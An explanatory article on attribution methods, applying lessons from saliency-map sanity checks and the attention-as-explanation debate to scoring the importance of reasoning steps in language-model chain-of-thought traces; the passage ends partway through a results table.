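# What the critiques of saliency maps teach about scoring the importance of reasoning steps

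## What saliency maps and step-importance scores measure

Attribution gives each part of an input a number for how much it influences a model's output. An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into classes such as "dog" or "fireboat". Its input parts are pixels, and researchers usually display their numbers as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map. For a language model, the parts can be words. Since 2023, and mostly since 2025, researchers have also scored the reasoning steps that a language model writes before it answers. Each step's number is called a step-importance score.

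Between 2017 and 2022, vision and language researchers showed that many sensible-looking saliency maps were a poor guide to which parts of the input the model had used, and they devised tests to catch these failures. Step-importance scores use much of the same mathematics. What each score measures strongly affects whether it fails in the same ways and whether the old tests still work on it.

### Four ways to attribute

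Which input to a linear model matters more can depend on whether we measure the effect of changing each input or the amount each contributes to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a formula that predicts an investor's capital in ten years, C, from two investments: C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. An extra dollar adds $1.05 if it goes into the first investment and $10 if it goes into the second, so the second matters far more when we measure the effect of a change. If the investor has put $10,000 into the first and $500 into the second, the first supplies $10,500 of the final $15,500 and the second supplies $5,000, so the first matters about twice as much when we measure contributions.

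Both replies are correct. Ancona and colleagues call the slopes (1.05 and 10) a local attribution because they describe the effect of tiny changes to the current input. The dollar amounts are a global attribution because they compare the current input with a reference point, here an investor who put in nothing.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the local idea to image classifiers. A linear function approximates a deep network near any one image, even though the network itself is not linear. The slopes of that function are the partial derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels, which together form the gradient. One backward pass through the network computes all of them. A pixel's saliency is the absolute value of its slope, so a small change to a pixel that is bright on the map would change the score a lot.

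A slope can be a poor guide to the effect of anything larger than a small change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a gradient-based score attributes none of the output to x, even though x is the only input. Multiplying the gradient by the input's value, which recovers the dollar amounts in the linear case, still gives 2 × 0 = 0.

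Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a reference input at which the model's output is neutral. This is usually a black picture for images and can be a zero embedding for text (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model). The method averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the distance between them. On the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1. The scores of all parts of the input always add up to the difference between the model's output on the actual input and its output on the reference, a property called completeness.

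The drawback is that the scores depend on the choice of reference. If we compare the investor with someone who has $9,000 in the first investment and nothing in the second, instead of someone who has nothing in either, the scores become $1,050 and $5,000. This reverses the ranking, even though the model and the input are the same.

The most direct method is to remove a part, run the model again and record how the output changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus covered portions of photographs to see which ones the classifier depended on. Removing one part at a time is called leave-one-out.

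| Method | Score of part i | Two investments | f(x) at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂S/∂xᵢ | 1.05 and 10 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ | 10,500 and 5,000 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα | 10,500 and 5,000 | 1 |
| Removal (leave-one-out) | S(x) − S(x with xᵢ = 0) | 10,500 and 5,000 | 1 |

Here S is the model's output, x the input and x′ the reference input, set to zero in both examples.

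*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 published methods that work by removal and shows that each is defined by three choices: how to remove a part, which model behaviour to observe, and how to summarise the effect. The first choice is difficult because a network cannot run on an image with a hole in it, so something has to fill the gap. The size of the removed part also matters. When Ancona and colleagues slid grey patches over an image, the resulting map highlighted the main subject only with the larger patches.

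The last three rows of the table agree on the linear model because its inputs do not interact. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with zero as the reference, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁. Leave-one-out gives full credit to both inputs, since setting either to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. A third method, which averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added, gives each a half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring their own answer to the even split is "somewhat subjective". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, explain that there is only one prediction to divide but an unknown score for every part, so infinitely many divisions fit. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method makes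 assumptions, and that a study should publish its assumptions with its heatmap.

### How a model writes its reasoning and reads it back

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text the model produces this way before its final answer. Each token of the trace becomes input for everything that follows. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) write in *Thought Anchors* that reasoning models "consume their own output tokens". Because the draw is random, the same question can lead to very different traces. A rollout is one completion sampled from a chosen point.

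Attention lets later tokens use information from earlier ones. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. For the current token, each head divides a fixed total weight among that token and the ones before it, and brings in information from each in proportion to its weight. Some heads, which Bogdan and colleagues call receiver heads, put most of their weight on a few earlier sentences. Heads cannot use information from later tokens, so the model's computation at a given step depends only on that step and what came before it.

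The reasoning traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied, on ten hard mathematics problems, averaged 144 sentences. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, split their traces at blank lines instead of full stops, and a small model in its "thinking" mode still produced hundreds of steps per problem, sometimes more than a thousand. Researchers have to choose where to split a trace, much as they have to choose the size of the grey patch.

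Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) published an early study applying gradient saliency to chain-of-thought prompting, *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*. They computed gradient scores with respect to the final answer for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on 50 questions from each of four datasets. They expected prompts with worked reasoning to raise the scores of the relevant words in the question. Instead, the scores fell on every dataset, though they varied less when the researchers reworded the questions or ran the model again. These results support only tentative conclusions, because chain-of-thought prompting barely improved the accuracy of models that small and the researchers had picked the "relevant" words by hand. The study also scored words in the question rather than steps of reasoning.

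Scores for whole steps now come in four families.

- Gradient scores measure how strongly a tiny change in the embeddings of one step would alter the probability of the tokens in a later step.
- Attention scores measure how much weight later tokens place on a step.
- Removal and corruption scores come from deleting a step, garbling it, or blocking attention to it, and then watching the answer or the later text.
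- Resampling scores compare rollouts that start before a step with rollouts that start after it.

### Which step matters most?

Suppose a model gets this question: a teacher has 3 boxes of 8 pens and gives away 5; how many are left? It writes:

1. First find the total number of pens, then subtract 5.
2. 3 × 8 = 24.
3. 24 − 5 = 19.
4. Check: 19 + 5 = 24, which is 3 boxes of 8.
5. The answer is 19.

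If a step "matters" when the answer needs it, the two calculations matter most. Had the model written 3 × 8 = 26, the mistake would have carried through to give 21. The plan and the check could both be removed without changing the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a step as important if the model can no longer reach the correct answer without it. The result still depends on how the test defines "without", because deleting only step 2 leaves its result, 24, in step 3.

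If "matters" means that a step is enough by itself, step 5 is clearly the most important, because a model given the question and "The answer is 19" only has to copy the answer. Nikankin and colleagues measure sufficiency as the share of five sampled completions that give the correct answer from a chosen subset of steps. A bare statement of the answer would get a perfect score without showing how the model reached it, so they remove such shortcut steps first. They also require the remaining steps to be reasonably probable as a continuation of the question, which the bare answer to a hard problem is not.

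A step can also matter because it changes which answer the model is likely to reach. A strong model will reach 19 in nearly every rollout from the question alone, so its steps barely change the probability of that answer. A weaker model might reach 19 in only 60% of rollouts, because it often takes 5 pens out of *each* box and answers 9. If that rises to 95% once the model has written the plan, the plan has added 35 percentage points, and the arithmetic can add 5 at most. Du and colleagues define a step's advantage as the change in the probability of a chosen outcome once the model has written the step. They accept that a logically necessary step can have an advantage of zero, because the model was going to write it, or something as good, anyway.

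The choice of measure also changes which sentences rank highest in real reasoning traces. Bogdan and colleagues scored the sentences of 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model in two ways. In the first, they stopped the model after each sentence, forced an immediate answer, and measured how far the distribution of answers had moved, using KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Calculations scored highest. In the second, they let the model continue freely, 100 times per sentence, and compared rollouts that contained the sentence with rollouts where the model had written something with a different meaning. By this measure, plans and expressions of doubt, including the "Wait..." sentences in which a model turns back, scored higher than calculations.

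The two scores differ in one of their traces. The problem asks how many binary digits a certain hexadecimal number has, and the model is moving towards the wrong answer, 20. In sentence 13 it sets out to convert the number properly, and the share of rollouts that end in the correct answer, 19, rises sharply. But when the model is forced to answer at that point, its accuracy is zero, presumably because it has decided to do the conversion but has not done any of it yet. Rollouts are therefore better for finding where the reasoning was corrected, and forced answers are better for finding when the result became available.

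### Faithfulness and plausibility

A score can fit its own definition and still mislead the person who looks at it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers had often treated as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. A system trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible ones whether or not they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it, when giving no explanation might be safer.

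They also describe a fictional heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use it would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights signal a correct output, even though the heatmap shows nothing about how the model works. They therefore advise keeping human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, since people who could tell which explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need an explanation.

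The same caution applies when a person or another language model reads the pens trace and names "24 − 5 = 19" as the key step. That choice is a judgment about which step looks important, and finding out what the model relied on takes a separate measurement.

With reasoning traces, "faithful" can also describe either the trace or the scores given to its steps, and the two are easy to confuse. The trace is a kind of explanation, but it need not match the computation that produced the answer, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. A step score is a further explanation, of how much a step in the trace mattered to the answer. A faithful score can reveal an unfaithful trace, for instance by giving zero to a step that is presented as a check but didn't check anything.

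Jacovi and Goldberg did not want research on faithfulness to become a search for counterexamples. Every explanation simplifies, so every method will fail on some input, and they called the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs, but there is no settled way to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, reports that researchers still use proxies with different assumptions, and that their conclusions can change with the task and the model.

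### How steps differ from pixels

Blacking out part of a photograph also damages the image, and Wang and colleagues point out how hard it is to separate the effect of the damage from the effect of losing that part. Reasoning steps, unlike pixels, are written by the model, so a step can be replaced with another that the same model could have written at that point. Researchers call such replacements on-policy, and text that the model would not have written off-policy. This approach can take a lot of computation, since at the 50 rollouts per step that Du and colleagues used, a trace of 300 steps takes 15,000 completions.

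Steps also come in order, while all the pixels of an image arrive at once. The plan in the pens trace affects the answer mostly through the calculations that follow it. A score measures only the plan's direct effect if those calculations are held fixed, but its total effect if the model writes them again. These two effects can be very different. Editing an early step can also make the trace contradict itself later.

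Reasoning steps also repeat information. The number 19 appears in three of the five steps, so deleting any one of them removes little. If the model is free to continue after the deletion, it may write the missing step again or correct an error. An image classifier may also have redundant evidence, such as two dogs in one picture, but it cannot restore a deleted part of the image. Bogdan and colleagues list both problems as limitations of their methods, which do not yet handle sentences with several sufficient causes or the model's correction of its own errors.

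Finally, people can read reasoning steps. Unlike a pixel, a step such as "Let me check again" describes its own role, and readers are tempted to believe the description. Du and colleagues give two sentences from a single solution to a geometry problem that read like the same kind of self-check. One raises a possible error in the setup, and the other a possible misplacement of point A. The first did not change the probability of the model's final answer. The second revealed a wrong sign and raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%.

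## The random-weights test: does a score depend on what the model learned?

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold everything the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers and recomputed the saliency maps. A classifier with random weights has learned nothing, so if its map of a bird photograph looks much like the trained classifier's map, that map cannot explain what the trained classifier learned.

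An edge detector shows how easily people could miss this. It marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with several kinds of saliency map and found some of them strikingly similar. Many of the edges in a photograph of a bird belong to the bird, so a viewer who knows that the classifier answered "bird" can easily mistake the outline for the reason for that answer.

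### Randomizing weights and labels

The random-weights test has two versions. The cascading version randomizes the layer nearest the output first and works down, recomputing the saliency map at each stage, until no learned weights remain. The layer-by-layer version randomizes a single layer and leaves the others as trained, to find out which layers the map depends on.

Another test uses a network trained on shuffled labels, so that a handwritten 7 might be labeled 2. The network is trained until it matches more than 95% of these labels, which it can only do by memorizing, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If a method draws the same map for this network as for a properly trained one, the map doesn't depend on how images relate to their true labels. In the paper's medical example, if someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stay the same, they don't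 explain the diagnoses.

The largest network was Inception v3, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and they randomized its weights in 17 stages. They also used small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing), and ran the label test only on these. They compared maps using rank correlation, both with and without the signs of the scores. Rank correlation is 1 when both maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. They also used two measures of visual similarity, one of which, SSIM, compares the maps patch by patch.

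The plain gradient passed, since its maps changed a lot in both tests. GradCAM, which draws a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, also passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed, however many layers were random. This method is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and it makes clean, attractive pictures. The maps from Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation, also barely changed.

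With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the bird was still visible after several stages of randomization, and the unsigned rank correlation stayed high. But the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, so even random gradients produce a noisy copy of the picture. In an MNIST image, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero everywhere except on the digit, whatever the weights are.

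A network's architecture can also make edges stand out in a saliency map without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one small filter over the image, then applies ReLUs and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring ReLUs are active. Inside a uniform region, every pixel has the same pattern of active ReLUs and therefore the same score. At an edge, the pattern changes, which changes the scores.

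### How much a pass or a failure means

An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a random network's map may highlight the digit, and so may a correct map of a trained network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this similarity comes from the task and is not evidence about the method. The task shapes both the trained network and the pictures used to test it, so an experiment on one task cannot separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the task.

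Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which they knew what a correct map should show. In one, the network had to decide whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. On ordinary digits, guided backpropagation now gave this network a clearly different map from a random network's. In another, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one. It therefore passed the test it had previously failed, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld support this with example maps rather than similarity scores, but the examples are enough to show that a method that fails on MNIST or ImageNet does not necessarily fail on every task. They still accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they worry that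 this requirement may be too weak to separate one method from another.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test can rank methods in the wrong order. They took 1,000 ImageNet images, replaced the highest-scoring patches with blurred copies, and measured how far the classifier's output fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although all three did better than it on the randomization test.

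Binder and colleagues give two reasons why the test can misjudge a method. The first is that SSIM depends on how the two maps vary together, so a method that outputs fresh noise each time gets a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps them pass. The second is that randomizing from the top leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map has to leave the lake dark both before and after randomization. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry information around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of such a network, its outputs stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too. They also cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly showing that integrated gradients pass the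 cascading test when the comparison keeps the signs.

They advise using the test only to check whether randomization affects the explanation at all, never to rank the methods that pass. To repair the test, Hedström et al. (2023) propose two variants in *Sanity Checks Revisited*. One uses repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise. The other replaces the similarity measure with a check of whether the explanation becomes more complex once all the weights are random. They report that both variants made the test more reliable, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) presents the same two.

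### The same test on text

Results from images do not transfer directly to language. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the cascading test on Inception and on BERT, a language model they trained to label sentences as positive or negative. On images, integrated gradients kept the structure of the picture, and leaving out the multiplication by the input roughly halved the SSIM score. On text, with or without the multiplication, the median cosine similarity between the new and original scores was close to zero, meaning they had almost nothing in common.

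The difference arises because the method gets one score per word by scoring each of the hundreds of coordinates in the word's embedding and adding up the results. The positive and negative scores largely cancel, which removes the imprint of the input. These experiments are small, with figures averaged over ten inputs, and BERT was classifying sentences rather than writing its own reasoning. But they show that how a method combines many small scores into one can decide whether it passes the random-weights test.

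### Ranking steps by their gradients

The closest work on reasoning steps combines small scores in a different way. Nikankin and colleagues, who count a step as important if the model cannot reach the correct answer without it, first measure how strongly every step influences every later one. For an earlier step sᵢ and a later step sⱼ, the influence is

I(sᵢ, sⱼ) = ‖ ∂(Σₜ Pₜ) / ∂E(sᵢ) ‖

where Pₜ is the probability that the model gave to token t of the later step, the sum runs over all the tokens of that step, and E(sᵢ) holds the embeddings of the earlier step's tokens. The gradient has one slope for each coordinate of each token. The double bars mean squaring all the slopes, adding them and taking the square root, which gives a single number. Doing this for every pair fills a matrix, at the cost of one backward pass per later step. In the trace about the boxes of pens, we would expect a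 large entry for the influence of "3 × 8 = 24" on "24 − 5 = 19".

They used five reasoning models and two sets of math problems, HARP and MATH-500. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved with its reasoning and usually failed without it. After removing steps that gave the answer away, they cut each trace at the first point where the model could reliably answer, which left between 34% and 64% of the steps on average. Between 114 and 235 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 remained at the end, depending on the model.

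The search for a small sufficient set then has two stages. The first starts from the last remaining step, keeps the earlier steps that supply a set share of the influence on it, and repeats this for each step it keeps. The share starts at 10% and rises until the model answers correctly in at least four of five samples and the shortened text is still reasonably probable given the question. The second stage ranks the surviving steps by their average influence on later steps and tries deleting them one by one, lowest first. If both requirements still hold, the step stays deleted. Otherwise it is restored and tried again after other steps have been deleted.

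Nikankin and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. In one, Gemini-2.5-Pro, an outside language model, read the trace, then picked out and ranked the steps that contribute to the answer. In the other, the search tried deletions in random order. The table gives the average size of the final set as a percentage of the shortened trace. A smaller set means the method found more steps the model could do without.

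| Problems | Model | Random order | Gemini's ranking | Gradient ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | GPT-OSS-20B | 26.2 | 31.7 | 23.0 |
| HARP | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 29.7 | 41.0 | 26.4 |
| HARP | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 29.2 | 41.4 | 27.0 |
| HARP | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 32.1 | 40.7 | 28.1 |
| HARP | OLMo-3-7B | 24.1 | 35.3 | 26.3 |
| MATH-500 | GPT-OSS-20B | 33.4 | 42.5 | 30.8 |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 26.0 | 31.4 | 22.1 |
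| MATH-500 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 24.8 | 35.0 | 23.1 |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 30.0 | 41.6 | 27.8 |
| MATH-500 | OLMo-3-7B | 21.8 | 34.1 | 18.0 |

Random order beat Gemini's ranking in all ten rows, by 5 to 12 percentage points. The gradient ranking beat random order in nine rows, but only by 1.7 to 4.0 points, and lost to it for OLMo-3 on HARP. Nikankin and colleagues write that the gradient method "consistently" gives the smallest sets, but it did not in that row. They also report that it found the smallest set on more individual problems than either alternative. The table has no margins of error, and set sizes varied between problems with a standard deviation of 11 to 18 points, so chance could explain the narrowest gaps. Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave similar results to the plain gradient on MATH-500.

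The comparison is also not fully matched, because the random variant skips the first stage and considers every step for deletion, which makes it much slower. Skipping the first stage could help the random variant, since each deletion depends on only five samples and more attempts give more chances to pass by luck. It could also hurt, since the other methods can discard many steps at once before the slow deletions begin. A fairer control would run the gradient ranking without the first stage, or give the random variant a first stage that discards the same number of steps at random.

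A likely explanation for Gemini's poor result is that it kept the steps that a proof needs, many of which the model could fill in for itself. The result does not mean that Gemini misread the mathematics. In Du and colleagues' study, which defined importance differently, a language model that judged the text also failed to identify the consequential steps precisely.

### What the probes detect

Nikankin and colleagues then tested whether a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a step, indicate whether the step is important. They trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict this from the activations. They counted steps discarded in the first stage as removable and steps in the final set as important, and left out the steps in between. There were equal numbers of each kind, so guessing would be right half the time. The probes were right at least 80%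 of the time. Because activations at a step cannot depend on later text, this information is there before the model has written anything that uses the step.

The probes' accuracy fell to between 57% and 76% when the model was given each step without the preceding text. Gemini judged 1,500 steps for each model and dataset and was at most 60% accurate, even when given the whole trace. The probe figures are probably slightly too high, because Nikankin and colleagues report the best accuracy reached at any point during training, measured on the same steps they use for evaluation.

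As a version of the random-weights test, they passed the traces through a randomly initialized model of the same architecture and trained a probe on its activations. This probe did worse than the probes on trained models but better than chance, so some of what a probe picks up doesn't depend on what the model learned. Even random weights turn different words into different activations, so a probe can still use the wording of a step.

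Their labels came from a search that used gradients, so a probe might have learned only to predict gradients from activations. To check this, they trained new probes on labels from the random-order search, and accuracy stayed between 75% and 83%. With random labels, it fell to 50%. This is good evidence that the probes do not depend on the gradient ranking. However, the two sets of labels must have been produced somewhat differently, because the random-order search has no first stage to supply the removable steps.

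They also tested whether superficial features could explain the result. They measured each step's position, its length, how many numbers and arithmetic symbols it contained, how much it repeated earlier steps or the question, and whether it contained phrases such as "let me check". No single feature correlated strongly with the probe's predictions. A linear regression on all these features beat chance but did much worse than the probe, perhaps partly because it is a simpler kind of model.

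It is less clear that the probes reveal what a particular model relies on. When Nikankin and colleagues passed one model's traces through a second model, a probe trained on the second model's activations predicted the first model's important steps just as well. They take this as a sign that importance is a fairly universal concept. The result also fits a more modest explanation, that any competent model can recognize which steps in a trace the answer depends on, whether or not it wrote them.

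*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that probes can also predict importance scores that come from resampling, and argues that this makes the scores less likely to be artifacts of the measurement. That conclusion needs more support, because a worthless score that only counted how far into the trace a step came would also be easy to predict from activations. Comparing the probe's accuracy with that of a probe on a random model would show how much of it depends on training, and comparing it with the accuracy of predictions from position alone would show whether the score contains anything more.

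### Running the test on a reasoning trace

None of these experiments shows whether the ranking of steps itself would change if the model had random weights. Apparently nobody has tested this on a written reasoning trace, so we can only infer what would happen from how the scores work.

The test would be simple for gradient and attention scores. A researcher would randomize the model's layers from the output layer down, feeding it the same trace from the trained model at each stage, then recompute the step scores and measure their rank correlation with the originals. Language models have skip connections around their layers, so the scores should stay partly similar while only some layers are random. The result with every layer random matters most, and it should come from several sets of random weights.

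A random model's step scores would probably still have a pattern. The influence score squares every slope, so positive and negative values cannot cancel as they did in the BERT experiment. If every token had slopes of the same size, a step's score would grow with the square root of its length, so a 40-token step would score twice as high as a 10-token step.

Position would also affect the scores. Freshly initialized attention heads spread their weight almost evenly over all the tokens they can use, so the 11th token gives each one about 1/11 of its weight and the 1,000th gives each about 1/1,000. In a 1,000-token text, the 10th token receives an average of about 0.46% of each later token's attention, and the 900th receives about 0.11%. Early steps would look four times as important as late ones, even in an untrained model. Length and position could therefore produce a sensible-looking pattern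 in traces that has nothing to do with training, as edges do in photographs.

The nearest experiment uses delivery routes rather than text. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) studied networks that plan a route one stop at a time, and used gradients to score the locations behind each choice. In networks with a standard attention design, disturbing the top-scoring location changed the choice about 47% of the time with trained weights and 27% of the time with random weights. In two designs that represent the locations as a graph, the rate fell from 49% to 12% and from 47% to 14%. Afifi concludes that part of the attention network's saliency comes from its architecture. The experiment measures how well the scores predict changes in the output, not how similar the trained and random networks' scores are. It shows that the random-weights test is practical for a network that makes decisions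 in sequence, and that the result can depend on the architecture.

We can't learn anything about resampling from this test, because a model with random weights writes gibberish, and its rollouts almost never reach an answer, whichever step they start from. Every step would score about zero, whatever it scored with the trained model, so resampling is bound to pass. The same is true of any score based on how often the model gives the right answer. We already know that these scores depend on the trained model, but not whether we can learn more about a step from them than from its length or position.

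Three substitutes could help test whether a score depends on what the model learned. The simplest is random order, which works for any score used to choose steps for deletion. Comparing a ranking with random order shows whether the ranking is useful, but a ranking by length might also beat random order.

The second is to rank steps by position alone or by length alone and evaluate those rankings the same way. Nikankin and colleagues compared such features with their probe's predictions but did not use them to order the deletions. Ranking by position could do well. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models typically settle on an answer quite suddenly, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ends, and that later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. A rule that scored every late step zero would therefore often be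 right without any information about the model. Nikankin and colleagues removed much of this advantage by cutting the trace where the model can first answer.

The third is to rescore the trace with the model from before its reasoning training. That model writes fluent text, so its rollouts are meaningful. If its scores differed, the original scores would reflect something that reasoning training changed. If they matched, the result would be ambiguous in the way Yona and Greenfeld described for MNIST, because the problem might require both models to depend on the same steps. Tasks in which the two models should rely on different steps would resolve this ambiguity. An equivalent of the shuffled-label test would take a lot of compute, because it would mean training a reasoning model on problems with the wrong answers attached.

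### Verdict

The failure recurs most clearly when a language model ranks the steps by reading them. Gemini, like an edge detector, produced its ranking without using the model under study, and deleting steps in random order worked better. Gradient scores have a small advantage over random order, which is mildly encouraging but does not show that the scores depend on training. Whether they do is still unknown, and testing it would take little compute.

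The random-weights test works as a yes-or-no check on gradient and attention scores, but not on resampling scores, where rankings of steps by position and by length should replace it. Those two rankings take almost no compute, so any study that proposes a step-importance score ought to report how they perform.

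## The attention debate and the sentences that models attend to

Attention weights take less extra computation than any other step score, because the model computes them anyway. They also look like an explanation, since each weight is a share of a fixed total. In 2019, NLP researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, and the same question now applies when the weights are used to score sentences in a reasoning trace.

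The models in the attention debate were much simpler than today's. An LSTM, a network that processes words one at a time, read the text in both directions and produced a list of numbers for each word, called its hidden state. A single attention layer gave each hidden state a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and a classifier made its prediction from the weighted average. Researchers often coloured the words by weight and treated those with high weights as the reasons for the prediction.

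### Weak correlations and interchangeable weights

Jain and Wallace (2019) argue in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain predictions faithfully, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance, and replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction. Neither expectation held consistently in their tests on text classification, question answering and inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

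They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs in a text that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, which means they agreed on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated scores. Between attention and leave-one-out, the average was about 0.30. On posts about hockey or baseball, the averages for both comparisons were between 0.05 and 0.14. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much more than either agreed with attention.

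To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times and often found that the output barely changed, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the classifier's output within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. Diabetes diagnosis was an exception. A few words in a hospital record can settle that diagnosis, and moving the weights away from them did change the prediction for patients who had the disease.

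Jain and Wallace concede that it is subjective how strong the correlations "should" be, and that the many irrelevant words in a text may lower τ. They also accept that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied an easier standard. They asked only whether the weights show which hidden states matter to the classifier, and ignored how those states relate to the original words. They set one weight to zero, scaled up the others to restore the total, and ran the classifier again. Removing the hidden state with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in the models they report most fully, in 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the predicted class, even though these models typically divided their attention among ten or fewer sentences.

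They then removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the predicted class changed. Ranking by attention usually required fewer removals than a random order, but ranking by gradients with respect to the attention weights required fewer still. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, gradients did better than attention on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

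When Jain and Wallace replaced an LSTM encoder with one that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. An LSTM's hidden state for "was" can contain information from "waste" a few words away, so a high attention weight on "was" doesn't mean the word itself mattered. This is a serious concern for reasoning models, which mix information between tokens in each of their dozens of layers.

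### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the alternative weights. Because an average film review in the data has 179 words and the classifier outputs a single number, many sets of weights are bound to give the same output. Jain and Wallace had also chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that even if such a model exists, the original weights could still be one of several explanations.

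They proposed four tests, which they ran on LSTM classifiers.

In their first test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model with equal attention weights on every word. If this version does just as well, the task doesn't need attention and can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. On two news datasets the scores fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped both datasets from the later tests.

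Next they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting weights, to measure how much attention varies by chance. It varied little on short film-review sentences but a lot on patients without diabetes, so finding different attention weights for those patients is less impressive.

In the third test, they trained a simple model that processes each word without its context and combines the words using weights supplied from elsewhere. If the LSTM's attention weights help this model, those weights must contain information about which words are useful. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

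| Data | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, its own weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
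| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

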